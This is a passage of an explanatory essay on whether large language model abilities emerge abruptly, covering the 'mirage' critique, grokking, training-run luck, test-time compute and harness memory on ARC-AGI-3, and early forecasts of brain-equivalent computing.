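Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. Wei's full list has 137 examples, many from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers.

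Scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading, because they may still rise at a larger scale. This happened with the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing after seeing one example, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with much the same design, but with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

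The scale at which an ability appears can vary between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not, even though the PaLM model had used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suspected that better training data and some differences in design explained the result.

These models are now outdated. Berti and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 96.4% on a set of school maths problems. The debate over how to interpret the older models' curves still matters, because the same question arises whenever a new model does something its predecessors could not.

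### Ten digits right or no credit

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

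| Accuracy per digit | Average number of digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a model scores only when it gets all ten digits of an answer right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.50 to 0.80, it has learned a great deal, but its score reaches only 11%. A smaller improvement, from 0.80 to 0.99, then raises the score to 90%. The loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so if loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly, and the scoring rule produces the steep climb.

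Small tests and gaps in size between models make improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a gradual improvement between those sizes would look sudden.

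Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If the probability a model assigns to the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The scores then improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the original strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

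They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. This would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks were scored in those two ways anyway. They tested the idea more directly by creating a jump on purpose. As they enlarged a network that reconstructs images, its average error fell steadily, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply.

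Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They noted that the improvement in loss didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, not that language models can't have any.

### Do any jumps survive a gentler score?

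A smoother score may also be a worse measure of the ability. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance hardly distinguished hard questions from easy ones and did not track exact match closely.

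Someone paying an invoice needs every digit to be right, so a model with 80% accuracy per digit is useless to them, while one with 99% is nearly usable. In this sense, the useful ability does appear quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. Their calculation explains why the share of fully correct answers rises steeply, but the rise is still real.

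Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes, though the evidence varies in quality. Wei and colleagues found three text-producing tasks on which scores jumped even under methods that gave partial credit. But two of those methods, BLEU and ROUGE, measure overlapping pieces of text, and Schaeffer's simulations showed that a slight rise in token errors makes both scores fall sharply. BLEU and ROUGE are therefore poor checks on whether the scoring method caused the jumps.

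A 2024 study by Du and colleagues is stronger evidence that abilities can appear suddenly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on two collections of exam questions. Performance still jumped when they measured it with the Brier score or the probability given to the correct choice. Schaeffer's group had found that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps for Google's LaMDA models on the BIG-Bench tasks they checked, so whether abilities appear suddenly may depend on the task.

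The answer also depends on how large a jump must be to count as sudden. Schaeffer's group divided the total change in score by the median change between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues imagine four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median change is 10, which gives 8.5. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's cut-off was 100, so the jump from 20% to 90% would not have counted.

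In 2025, Sun and Wang used public leaderboard results from thousands of models to look for sudden jumps in ability. None of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition as model size increased. However, if one family of models improves suddenly at 7 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, an average over many families will rise gradually. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a size threshold shared by all models than against jumps within a family. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

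### When one missing skill spoils the answer

A real jump could occur if a task needs several skills at once. To solve a word problem, a model may have to understand the question, choose the right operation, do the arithmetic and give the answer in the required form. A model with three of these skills may score zero until it learns the fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this type, in which text contains many separate subtasks, or "quanta", and larger networks have room to learn more of them.

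Many tasks might depend on the same missing skill. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. A model that becomes good at learning from examples could therefore improve on many tests at once. Berti and colleagues caution that models have advanced so much since then that the finding may no longer apply.

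Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, separated two skills needed for MMLU, the exam collection on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. A model must know the subject and reply with one of the offered letters. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

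When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. Guessing among four letters gives 25%, so a model could gain that much just by learning the format. When the questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 models scored at about the guessing level or better. A model three times larger learned the format every time when they made up only 10%.

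### The luck of the training run

At the 10% mixture, some half-billion-parameter models learned the format and others didn't, though they differed only in their random values. Zhao and colleagues argue that such luck explains many apparent thresholds, because developers usually train just one model of each size.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each network size, they trained hundreds of copies with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the copies formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of copies that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew.

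Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed run scores 5%. If the chance of success at four network sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the average scores are 22%, 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains only one network of each size might see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and another who uses different random seeds might see the jump one size earlier or later.

Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they used a continuous score, so exact-match scoring had not created them. They also found a real threshold at three layers. No network with fewer layers could do the longer sums, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three. Most runs succeeded only in networks well above this minimum size. In this task, a network needed a minimum capacity to succeed, and capacity beyond that mainly made success more likely.

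Nobody trains the largest models hundreds of times, so researchers don't know how much luck matters for models of that size. Zhao's language-model experiment reset only the last layers, which may not produce the same variation as training from scratch.

### Learning the answers first and the rule later

Abilities can also appear suddenly when a network doesn't grow at all. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries hidden. The networks soon got every training entry right but did badly on the hidden ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on the hidden entries jumped to nearly 100%. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

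In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again at 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

The network used the same idea. It represented each number x or y by the sine and cosine of its angle and combined them with a rule from school trigonometry:

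cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

It then scored each possible answer z by cos(x + y − z), which is highest when z is correct. With 113 positions on the clock, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart and would get almost the same score. The network solved this by using several clocks that turn at different speeds, because only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

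This method replaces a table of 12,769 sums with one procedure. Nanda and colleagues could also watch the procedure develop. The network first memorized its training examples, and then the trigonometric circuit grew gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy then rose suddenly when training removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering.

Grokking shows that the same storage and speed can support either a list of answers or a general rule. It doesn't by itself explain jumps between small and large models, because the network's size never changes. Li and colleagues reported something similar in 2025 in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which kept getting better at maths, coding and other tasks long after its training loss had levelled off. The model learned different groups of data at different times, so many small jumps could add up to a smooth average.

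### Thresholds in loss and in storage

Du and colleagues proposed that an ability appears when loss falls below a particular level, whatever the model's size. They tested their three models repeatedly during training. On four of the twelve tasks, including MMLU and a set of maths problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to a certain value, and then improved. A small model that trained long enough to reach the same loss did about as well as a larger one.

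This finding was a correlation, and a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues found an exception to it. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained mainly on English, and trained two versions of it further to improve its Basque. They trained one version only on Basque text and the other on a mix of Basque and 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text. But the mixed version suddenly gained eight percentage points on multiple-choice questions, while the Basque-only version made no such jump. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and this loss of ability did not show up in how well it predicted Basque text.

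In another 2025 study, Gu and colleagues connected jumps directly to storage capacity. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, models learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share or model size, the models began to learn them, and the change was abrupt even in the loss.

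The explanation is that a model has limited room and training uses it where it reduces the loss most. Rare facts get no room until further detail about ordinary web text becomes less valuable. Gu and colleagues derived a formula for how often a fact must occur before a model learns it:

Threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α + 1)

M is the model's size, and α describes how quickly loss on web text falls with size. If α is 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 22 times rarer. This is good evidence that extra storage can produce a sudden gain, though most of the experiments test facts rather than reasoning.

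### How well can developers predict an ability?

If a score stays flat in small models, developers have to extrapolate a different measure to predict how larger models will perform. Berti and colleagues describe several methods from 2023 onwards, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds one that predicts loss on one dataset from loss on another.

| Method | How it works | Result | Main limit |
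|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil, 2023 | Let a small model try a problem many times and estimate its tiny chance of success | Progress becomes visible while ordinary scores are still zero | Tested on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters |
| Prediction through loss, 2024 | Predict loss from training compute, then the task score from loss | Relative errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for one with 13 billion | Depends on the mixture of training data |
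| Fine-tuning, 2024 | Train small models on the task and see how much sooner the ability appears | Predicts thresholds at up to four times the scale | Cannot look much further ahead |
| Loss to loss, 2025 | Relate loss on one dataset to loss on another | Extrapolates to about 20 times the training compute | Does not predict task scores by itself |

With a relative error of 10%, the prediction for a model that scores 50% might be 45% or 55%. That is accurate enough to help plan a training run, but this accuracy applies only to models moderately larger than the ones used to make the prediction.

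In 2023, OpenAI said it could predict aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used less than 1/10,000 of the compute. It did not publish the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Multiple-choice scores are difficult to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of three others 20%, it chooses correctly. If one wrong answer rises to 45%, the model chooses that instead, even with the correct answer still at 40%. A later study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in converting probabilities to a score makes the result less closely related to model size.

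Recent work has not removed these problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a "ladder" of small models predicts performance well when a model has to rank fixed options. It is much less clear what to extrapolate when the model has to write working code or an exact answer. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula and claims good predictions for models that differ a thousandfold in training compute.

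*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions of task performance as much noisier than predictions of loss. One reason is that post-training can greatly change a model's scores.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict scores from written descriptions of tests and examined the 100 largest errors. Tasks with several dependent steps accounted for 27% of them. In 32%, the predictor underestimated how mistakes add up from one step to the next, which is the effect in the ten-digit example. These were the worst cases, so the percentages don't indicate the size of a typical error.

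Most of these methods also start from a test chosen in advance. Developers can use them to help estimate when a model will pass that test, but not to work out which other abilities to look for, which is a serious gap for safety testing.

### Abrupt, predictable or reorganized?

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether a model's score rises abruptly, whether anyone can predict the rise, and whether the model's internal organization changes. The answers can differ. For example, water freezes abruptly and its molecules rearrange, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when it will happen.

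| Case | Was the rise abrupt? | Was it predictable? | Did the internal organization change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit sums with steady progress on each digit | Only in the share of whole answers right | Yes, from the accuracy per digit | Unknown |
| Nanda's modular addition network | Yes, in accuracy on new sums | Not from that accuracy, but the growing circuit gave advance signs | Yes, gradually |
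| Rare facts in Gu's experiments | Yes | Yes, from a formula | Training gave storage to new material, but nobody showed a new mechanism |
| The largest models in Sun and Wang's study | No | Not reliably | Unknown |

Schaeffer's argument is strongest against the claim that abilities appear abruptly. It also helps developers predict a model's score, because they can extrapolate the accuracy per digit and calculate the score from that. But he also told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". A smooth curve can't show whether that is true, because Nanda's circuit also grew smoothly and was still a new way of doing the task. Krakauer and colleagues would look inside the model for coarse-grained variables instead of examining the shape of the curve.

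In 2025, Yang and colleagues studied how language models complete patterns such as ABA, in which the first and third items match. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they found components that replaced words with abstract variables, others that worked out the next variable, and others that turned it back into a word. A simple decoder could identify the variable from the model's internal activity more than 98% of the time, even for words it had not been trained on.

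Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, had no reliable components for the first step and did badly on the task. Internal organization seems to have changed as models grew, but the comparison doesn't show that size caused the change or that it was sudden, because GPT-2 is also older and learned from different data. According to Berti and colleagues, nobody has yet checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for an internal mechanism of this kind.

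## Does letting an AI model think longer or hold more in view make it more intelligent?

Small and large models differ in what they have learned as well as in size, because each learns its own parameters. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping one trained model's parameters fixed and changing only how long it runs or how much text it can work with. Any change in what it solves must then come from the extra time or working space. The computation a trained model uses while answering is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the training compute used to produce the model.

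### Three kinds of speed

A faster machine might do the same steps sooner, make more attempts in parallel, or get through a longer sequence of steps. Suppose a model has ten minutes to solve a problem and its program takes four. On a chip twice as fast, it gives the same answer, right or wrong, in two minutes. The faster chip improves the answer only if the model uses the remaining eight minutes to try again or reason for longer.

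A program that needs fifteen minutes on the old chip would miss the ten-minute deadline there but meet it on the new chip, because the new chip completes more steps in ten minutes. This is what Dennett had in mind when he said that a slow mind can't act in a fast world. Within a fixed deadline, faster hardware therefore helps only by allowing more attempts or more steps.

### Making many attempts

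Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% in ten attempts, 87% in 40, and more than 99% in 100. But a model could also average 5% by always solving one problem in twenty and never solving the rest, and then repetition would add nothing. Someone also has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

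*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. The models it tested are now old, but the same arithmetic still applies.

| Task | Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Competition programming | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
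| Maths problems | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Competition programming | Eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each software fault on any attempt, 30 independent attempts per fault would have fixed over 99% of them. It fixed only 56% with 250 attempts per fault, so its chance on many of the faults must have been close to zero.

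The maths result for Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, probably overstates the model's ability. Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer, and if that is a whole number below 100, 10,000 random guesses will almost certainly include it. Random guessing is unlikely to produce a working program, and none of the Pythia models wrote one that passed. Repetition can only bring out abilities that a model already has, even if it rarely shows them.

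Most answers can't be checked automatically the way software tests check a program. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts at maths problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they had to pick one answer to each problem without knowing which was right, the best methods they tried, such as taking the most common answer, picked correctly for only 41.4% of problems, up from 40.5%. Taking the most common answer fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the right answer turns up in 5% of attempts and one wrong answer in 20%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

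A smaller model can sometimes make up for its size with more attempts. With the same total computation, a model with 8 billion parameters found correct answers to more maths problems than one with 70 billion, because it could try more often. But on competition programming, the larger model was almost always the better use of computation.

### Why some problems need steps in sequence

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the model is given a list of 1,000 swaps and has to output the ball's final position. If the model can write down the position after every swap, each step is easy, because it depends only on the previous position and the next swap.

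A model that answers immediately must process the whole list in its fixed number of layers. It needs fewer steps if it combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the list, and the model can't add layers to match.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute.

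| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not the cup problem for lists of every length, nor whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most slightly more, and still not the route problem |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | The cup problem, and any other that needs only a fixed number of states |
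| Proportional to n² | About 1 million | The route problem as well |
| Any fixed power of n | 1 billion for n³ | Every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

The limits in the table depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer and show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. The limits also concern inputs that grow without end, so a 100-layer network might in principle handle a million swaps in one pass, since those need only about 20 rounds.

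According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps in the same limited class. With unlimited written steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, so it can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. The model can also read these steps back, so they act as storage. An experiment that lets a model reason for longer therefore usually gives it more working memory as well as more time.

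Some problems have no known shortcut like combining swaps in pairs. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, yet extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The hypothesis is that many important problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, need more sequential steps, which more parallel computation can't replace. Another of the paper's examples is a grid of cells that follow simple rules, like the Game of Life.

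If they are right, a single total for computation is not enough, because it also matters how many operations a system can do one after another. Two systems with the same storage and the same number of operations per second can differ in this.

The practical evidence is less decisive than the theory. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer reasoning beat majority voting on four sets of maths problems when both used the same number of tokens. But voting may have lost because it is a poor way to pick out correct answers, and a reliable checker could have narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Most cases that come up in practice might be solvable in parallel, or an approximate answer might be good enough.

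### Where longer reasoning stops paying

Many current models let users choose how much effort goes into reasoning. According to OpenAI, the "max" setting of its GPT-5.6 model gives it more time than the level below to explore alternatives, check its work and revise its approach. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has five effort levels. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* compares the five levels on an index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

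| Effort | Index score | Tokens written during the tests | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

The model writes 45 to 49 tokens per second at every effort level, so the higher scores come from taking more steps, not faster ones. Going from low to medium effort used about 1.8 times as many tokens and added nine points, while going from extra high to max used about 1.7 times as many and added only two. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same flattening as typical of the models tested.

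Extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, which may be one reason the gains flatten. The gains also depend on training, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and a model without that training might only repeat itself. Vinge's fast dog had the same limitation, since extra time helps only a mind that can use it.

### A tiny network that runs many times

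If extra steps can partly replace extra layers, a very small network might do well by running repeatedly. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, tested this on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on Chollet's ideas about intelligence. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

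*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. The network keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it runs this sequence three times in each round of improvement. With 16 rounds, a puzzle passes through the equivalent of 672 layers (7 updates × 2 layers × 3 runs × 16 rounds).

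| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that this work won the competition's first prize for a paper. Large models have since scored far higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

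Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained versions of the network on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. The version with the fewest repetitions solved 63.2% of new puzzles and the best one solved 87.4%, but versions with even more repetitions did slightly worse. A network with four layers and half as many inner repetitions solved only 79.5%, despite having twice as many parameters. She attributes this to overfitting, in which a network with too many parameters and too little data fits its training examples instead of learning a general rule.

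The network was trained only on puzzles, and the design that worked best for Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test. For ARC-AGI, the network was run on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with changed colours, position or orientation, and its final answer was the one it gave most often. DeepSeek R1 is far less specialised in these puzzles, but it can also write code and answer questions about history.

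The figure of 7 million parameters also leaves out a lot of storage. The network learns a separate label for every version of every puzzle, and each label appears to consist of 512 numbers. Labels for 960 puzzles with 1,000 versions each would take roughly 490 million numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself contains. The network uses only one label at a time, but it can't attempt a new puzzle in the same way without first learning a label for it.

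The experiment shows that a network can solve many of these puzzles without hundreds of billions of parameters, and that repetition can help more than additional layers when data is scarce. It doesn't show that a tiny network can be generally intelligent. Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that nobody has yet explained why repetition helps so much more than a larger, deeper network, and that she has no theory to support her guess about overfitting.

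### How much can a model keep in view?

A model's context window is the amount of text it can consider at once. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra's window as 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 pages. The window's size limits how much text the model can hold, but not how well the model uses it. Psychologists found a similar difference in people, whose reasoning depends more on how well they work with information than on how much they can repeat back.

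Long games are a good test of this, because a player has to remember what earlier moves revealed. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 simple game environments where players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a good human player. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Thinking doesn't lower the score, so the test penalizes experience but not computation, as Chollet's definition of intelligence does.

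Leading models scored below 1% when the test came out. Replays in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* show that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for a different one. Sometimes they completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next one.

OpenAI suspected that part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what text the model receives. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept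 the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The model was the same, and the limit on its working space was nearly the same (175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which OpenAI says are almost equivalent for these games). The improvement therefore came from what filled the space. But OpenAI ran the experiment and had an interest in a higher score. It also reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

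### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, later made a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
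|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The fair comparison is at max effort, where the score rises from 62.7% to 98.6%, still a gain of about 36 points.

More thinking can't explain that gain, because the model did less of it. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level of effort. In the cases the model solved on both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The model scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at max effort. On the Standard harness, more effort usually helped, but the model did worse at low effort than with none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Much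 of the extra effort may have gone into rediscovering what the model had already worked out.

The comparison is strong evidence that memory between actions matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how that memory is organized. The Provider Adapter may keep more information than the model's own notes contain, and outsiders can't check this because OpenAI keeps the reasoning hidden. OpenAI also says it trains its models with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness makes the model work in an unfamiliar way. A model trained to rely on its own notes might lose much less performance under that harness.

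Better memory explains only part of the progress on this test. The 99.9% score circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the newer model scored 62.7% and the older one 7.8%, so changing the model made a large difference too. Some of that difference might come from practice on similar games. The Decoder raised this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Astra's training data runs to April 2026, a month after the test came out. Such practice wouldn't affect the comparison between harnesses, which used the same model.

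A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder describes a test in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the high score came from what the designers had built into the harness. OpenAI's memory system, by contrast, is a general feature that the company also uses in its products.

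With that system, Astra at max effort needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By Chollet's definition, a system that learns a game from less experience is more intelligent, so better memory made the model and its harness more intelligent at these games. ARC Prize doesn't claim the result amounts to AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness by deciding what to write down. Astra already does some of this, taking notes in its own compact notation, with symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. This resembles the compression that Krakauer and colleagues study, although they look for it inside the network. But people don't lose their train of thought after every move, and a person who did would probably play badly too. Whether 62.7% or 98.6% better represents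 Astra's intelligence depends on whether its memory system counts as part of the mind or as a tool.

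## How should AI be forecast if hardware is only part of the story?

GPT-6 Astra gained about 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize changed only the system that managed its memory. Someone forecasting AI from the speed and size of computers would have had no reason to expect this gain. Yet for decades, a standard way to predict human-level AI was to estimate how much computing a brain does and work out when a computer could do as much.

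### When would computers match the brain?

Turing (1950) made one of the earliest estimates of what AI would need when he proposed the imitation game, the original Turing test. Estimates of the brain's storage then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the lower figures and thought most of the space held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to play the game well, at least against a blind man. He thought machines were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but they lacked a program. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write 10^9 digits, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and teaching it.

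Hillis asked instead how much a person could learn. Experiments suggested that people memorize random syllables at less than 100 bits per second. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day over 20 years, and never forgot anything, would store:

100 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 42 billion bits

This agrees with his statement that the total would be under 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. But he knew of no evidence that people commit more than a few bits per second to long-term memory. At three bits per second, the total is 1.3 billion bits, close to his final estimate of 10^9 bits, give or take a factor of 100.

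The result depends heavily on whether people store what they see. The optic nerve carries more than a million times the 100 bits per second used in the calculation. If the brain kept it all, a 20-year-old would hold over 4 × 10^16 bits, but Hillis saw no evidence that the brain does this.

For speed, he guessed that a mind has to read a large part of its knowledge several times a second. Allowing for inefficient storage, he put the requirement at about 10^11 bits per second. The Connection Machine, the parallel computer he had designed, could already read its memory that fast.

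In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the retina to work out how much computing power would match the brain. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. For storage, he assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. He expected cheap computers to reach these levels in the 2020s.

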